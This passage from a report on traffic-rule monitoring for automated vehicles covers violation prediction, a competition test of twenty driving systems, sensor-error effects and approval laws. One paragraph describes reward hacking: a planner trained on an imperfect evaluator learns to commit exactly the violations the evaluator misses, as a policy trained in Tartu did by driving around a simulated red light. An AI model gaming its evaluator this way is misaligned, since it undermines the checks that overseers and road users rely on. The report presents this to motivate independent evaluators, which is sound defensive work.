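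Monitoring produced odd results even where the law gave exact numbers. In the motorway recordings, 95% of the monitored vehicles broke the speed rule, mostly because traffic was too dense for them to reach the minimum speed. One was driving at 55.5 km/h in a lane with a minimum of 100 km/h. The formula has no exception for congestion, and a reviewer would have to decide whether the legal provision has one.

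Yu and colleagues then installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations on a closed road. The vehicle followed too closely, cut in front of another vehicle and drove along a lane marking. The monitor detected all three and took about 1.3 milliseconds per calculation. This is fast enough for use on a real vehicle, but three deliberate violations provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

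### Predicting violations

By the time a monitor detects that another driver has run a red light, it may be too late to avoid a crash. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict violations by other road users up to four seconds ahead. They used three of the Munich motorway rules and the highD recordings.

The networks receive 1.6 seconds of data and estimate, for each of the next 20 time steps, whether the other vehicle will break the rule. Their inputs include the robustness of the rule's predicates, which shows whether a driver is getting closer to a violation. For comparison, the researchers predicted the vehicle's path and then checked whether that path broke the rule.

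| Rule | Share of time steps with a violation | How well prediction worked |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 36.65% | Equally well over all four seconds, no better than predicting the path first |
| Safe distance | 11.47% | Better than predicting the path first, but declining with time |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.02% | Partly for about two seconds, then not at all |

Speeding is easy to predict because a driver who is speeding now will probably still be speeding in four seconds. Unnecessary braking is harder to predict because it is extremely rare and, by definition, has no visible cause. If one time step in 5,000 contained such a violation, and a predictor detected 90% of them but raised a false alarm in 1% of lawful time steps, 98% of its alarms would be false.

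The safe-distance figure looks much lower than the one in the original Munich paper, where more than a third of vehicles broke the rule, but the two figures measure different things. A driver who follows too closely for ten seconds of a two-minute drive counts as a violator in a per-vehicle rate but breaks the rule only 8% of the time. Esterle and colleagues plotted both measures for their dual-carriageway rules. A developer who reports a violation rate should state whether it is per vehicle, per second, per kilometre or per situation in which the rule applied.

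Predictions can also concern the car itself. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate how well the car will obey several German motorway rules after the end of its planned trajectory. The planner uses this estimate to choose between trajectories, so it can avoid a manoeuvre that is lawful for the next few seconds but leads to a violation later. Because the estimate is learned, it can be wrong in unfamiliar traffic.

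### Twenty systems on one test course

Jian and colleagues built a monitor using their method of retrieving traffic law and tested it at a national competition in China. Twenty automated driving systems from research institutions drove through 15 urban scenarios on real roads with virtual traffic. The monitor was in the car's boot and received the paths of the car and the virtual road users.

Seventeen of the 20 systems crossed lane markings illegally. Some crossed double solid lines, while others changed lanes across a solid white line or straddled a dashed line for a long time. More than half failed to give way to emergency vehicles, to oncoming traffic at junctions without signals or to pedestrians at crossings. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems represent other road users as physical objects without recording who has priority.

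The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so the results do not show how often these systems break the law in normal traffic. They do show that most of the systems could not drive lawfully in situations that human drivers also find difficult. Experts confirmed all the reported violations. Jian and colleagues do not say how many violations the monitor missed. Counting those would require someone to review the drives without seeing the monitor's reports. The monitor's task was also easier in simulation, because it received the exact position of every pedestrian.

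### When the monitor shares the car's errors

A monitor in ordinary traffic has to rely on sensors. Yu and colleagues' monitor gets its data from the vehicle's own driving system, so if that system is wrong about the scene, the monitor is too. Suppose a misaligned camera makes everything appear 20 cm too far to the right. The car passes a cyclist on its right at 1.4 m in a town and stays 10 cm inside the solid centre line on its left:

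| | Reality | What the monitor receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the cyclist | 1.4 m | 1.6 m | Missed violation |
| Position at the centre line | 10 cm inside | 10 cm across | False alarm |

If the camera does not detect the cyclist, the monitor never activates the passing rule. If the monitor had relied on the remote assistant's wrong answer in January 2026, it would also have classed the Waymo car's drive past the school bus as lawful.

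Random measurement errors cause a different problem. The robustness of "always" is the smallest value over the whole manoeuvre, so a single bad measurement can trigger a false alarm. Suppose a car keeps a constant gap of 1.6 m and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A single measurement falls below 1.5 m with a probability of 16%. With three measurements, the chance of a false alarm is 40%, and with ten it is 82%. Sampling more often therefore causes more false alarms unless the program first smooths the measurements. The monitor could also report only gaps below 1.4 m, but it would then miss more real violations.

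The monitor therefore needs some information from outside the car's perception. A simulator provides exact positions. On the road, a developer can compare samples of the monitor's reports with roadside cameras, drone recordings or a second set of sensors. Maps can help with fixed rules. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to more than 1,500 km of road in OpenStreetMap, a free online map, so a program could look up a ban on crossing a line even if the camera misread the marking.

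Separate sensors do not help if both evaluators use the same wrong formula. Suppose each evaluator misses 5% of violations. If their errors are independent, only 0.25% of violations escape both. If two of the five percentage points come from a definition they share and the remaining errors are independent, about 2.1% escape both, more than eight times as many.

Training makes shared errors even more harmful. An evaluator that misses 1% of an ordinary driver's violations seems reliable, but a planner trained on rewards from that evaluator can learn to commit exactly the violations it misses, as the policy trained in Tartu did when it drove around the simulated red light. The developer should therefore have different people write the test evaluator from the statute, with their own predicates and scenes, and keep its results out of training. Even a proof that a monitor implements its formula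 correctly, like the one by Rizaldi and colleagues, does not replace an independent evaluator, because the training reward may use the same formula.

### What the approval laws require

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to be able to comply on its own with the traffic rules that apply to drivers (section 1e). The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the operating permit. Section 1g obliges the vehicle's keeper to store data such as position, speed and software version, for example after accidents, near-accidents and interventions by the technical supervisor. An investigator can later use these measurements and events to assess whether the vehicle complied with a rule, but the Act does not require the vehicle to record whether it complied with each rule.

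UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping already requires an active system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. The UN forum for vehicle regulations aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. Countries have six months to object to a new regulation, so this one could not enter into force before the end of 2026 even if adopted on schedule.

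Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, but the Act sets no numerical limit. If the authorities accepted one violation per 100,000 times a vehicle passes a cyclist, a developer would need about 300,000 passes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its vehicle meets that limit. A search like LawBreaker's could not provide this evidence, because it finds violations without measuring how often they occur.

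All three regimes require lawful behaviour and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. None obliges manufacturers to use machine-readable rules. The British Act comes closest, because it allows ministers to require digital information about traffic regulation measures, but traffic authorities would have to provide it.

### California's notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. According to AutoSpies (2026), state traffic law applied only to human drivers, so the police could cite driverless cars for parking violations but not for moving violations.

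New state rules based on Assembly Bill 1777 changed this on 1 July 2026, the Miami Herald (2026) reports. An officer who observes an alleged violation may now issue a notice to the manufacturer and may tell the car's remote operator to expect one, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. TechCrunch found no sign of a fine and describes the notices as data that the DMV can use to identify problems and take action. The notices, too, concern only how the car drove, not whether it used formalised rules.

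There seems to be no public count yet of the notices issued since July. A low count would be hard to interpret, because officers see only a tiny share of all driving and may not know every rule that applies.

The notices could be more useful if examined individually. An officer judges the car without using its sensors, formulas or training reward, so the officer's judgment is independent of them. The manufacturer can compare each notice with what its monitor recorded at the time. If the monitor classed a U-turn like the one in San Bruno as lawful, the map may lack a sign, the camera may have missed it, the formula may be wrong, or the officer may be mistaken. Each has a different remedy, so the manufacturer would have to identify the cause before changing the software.
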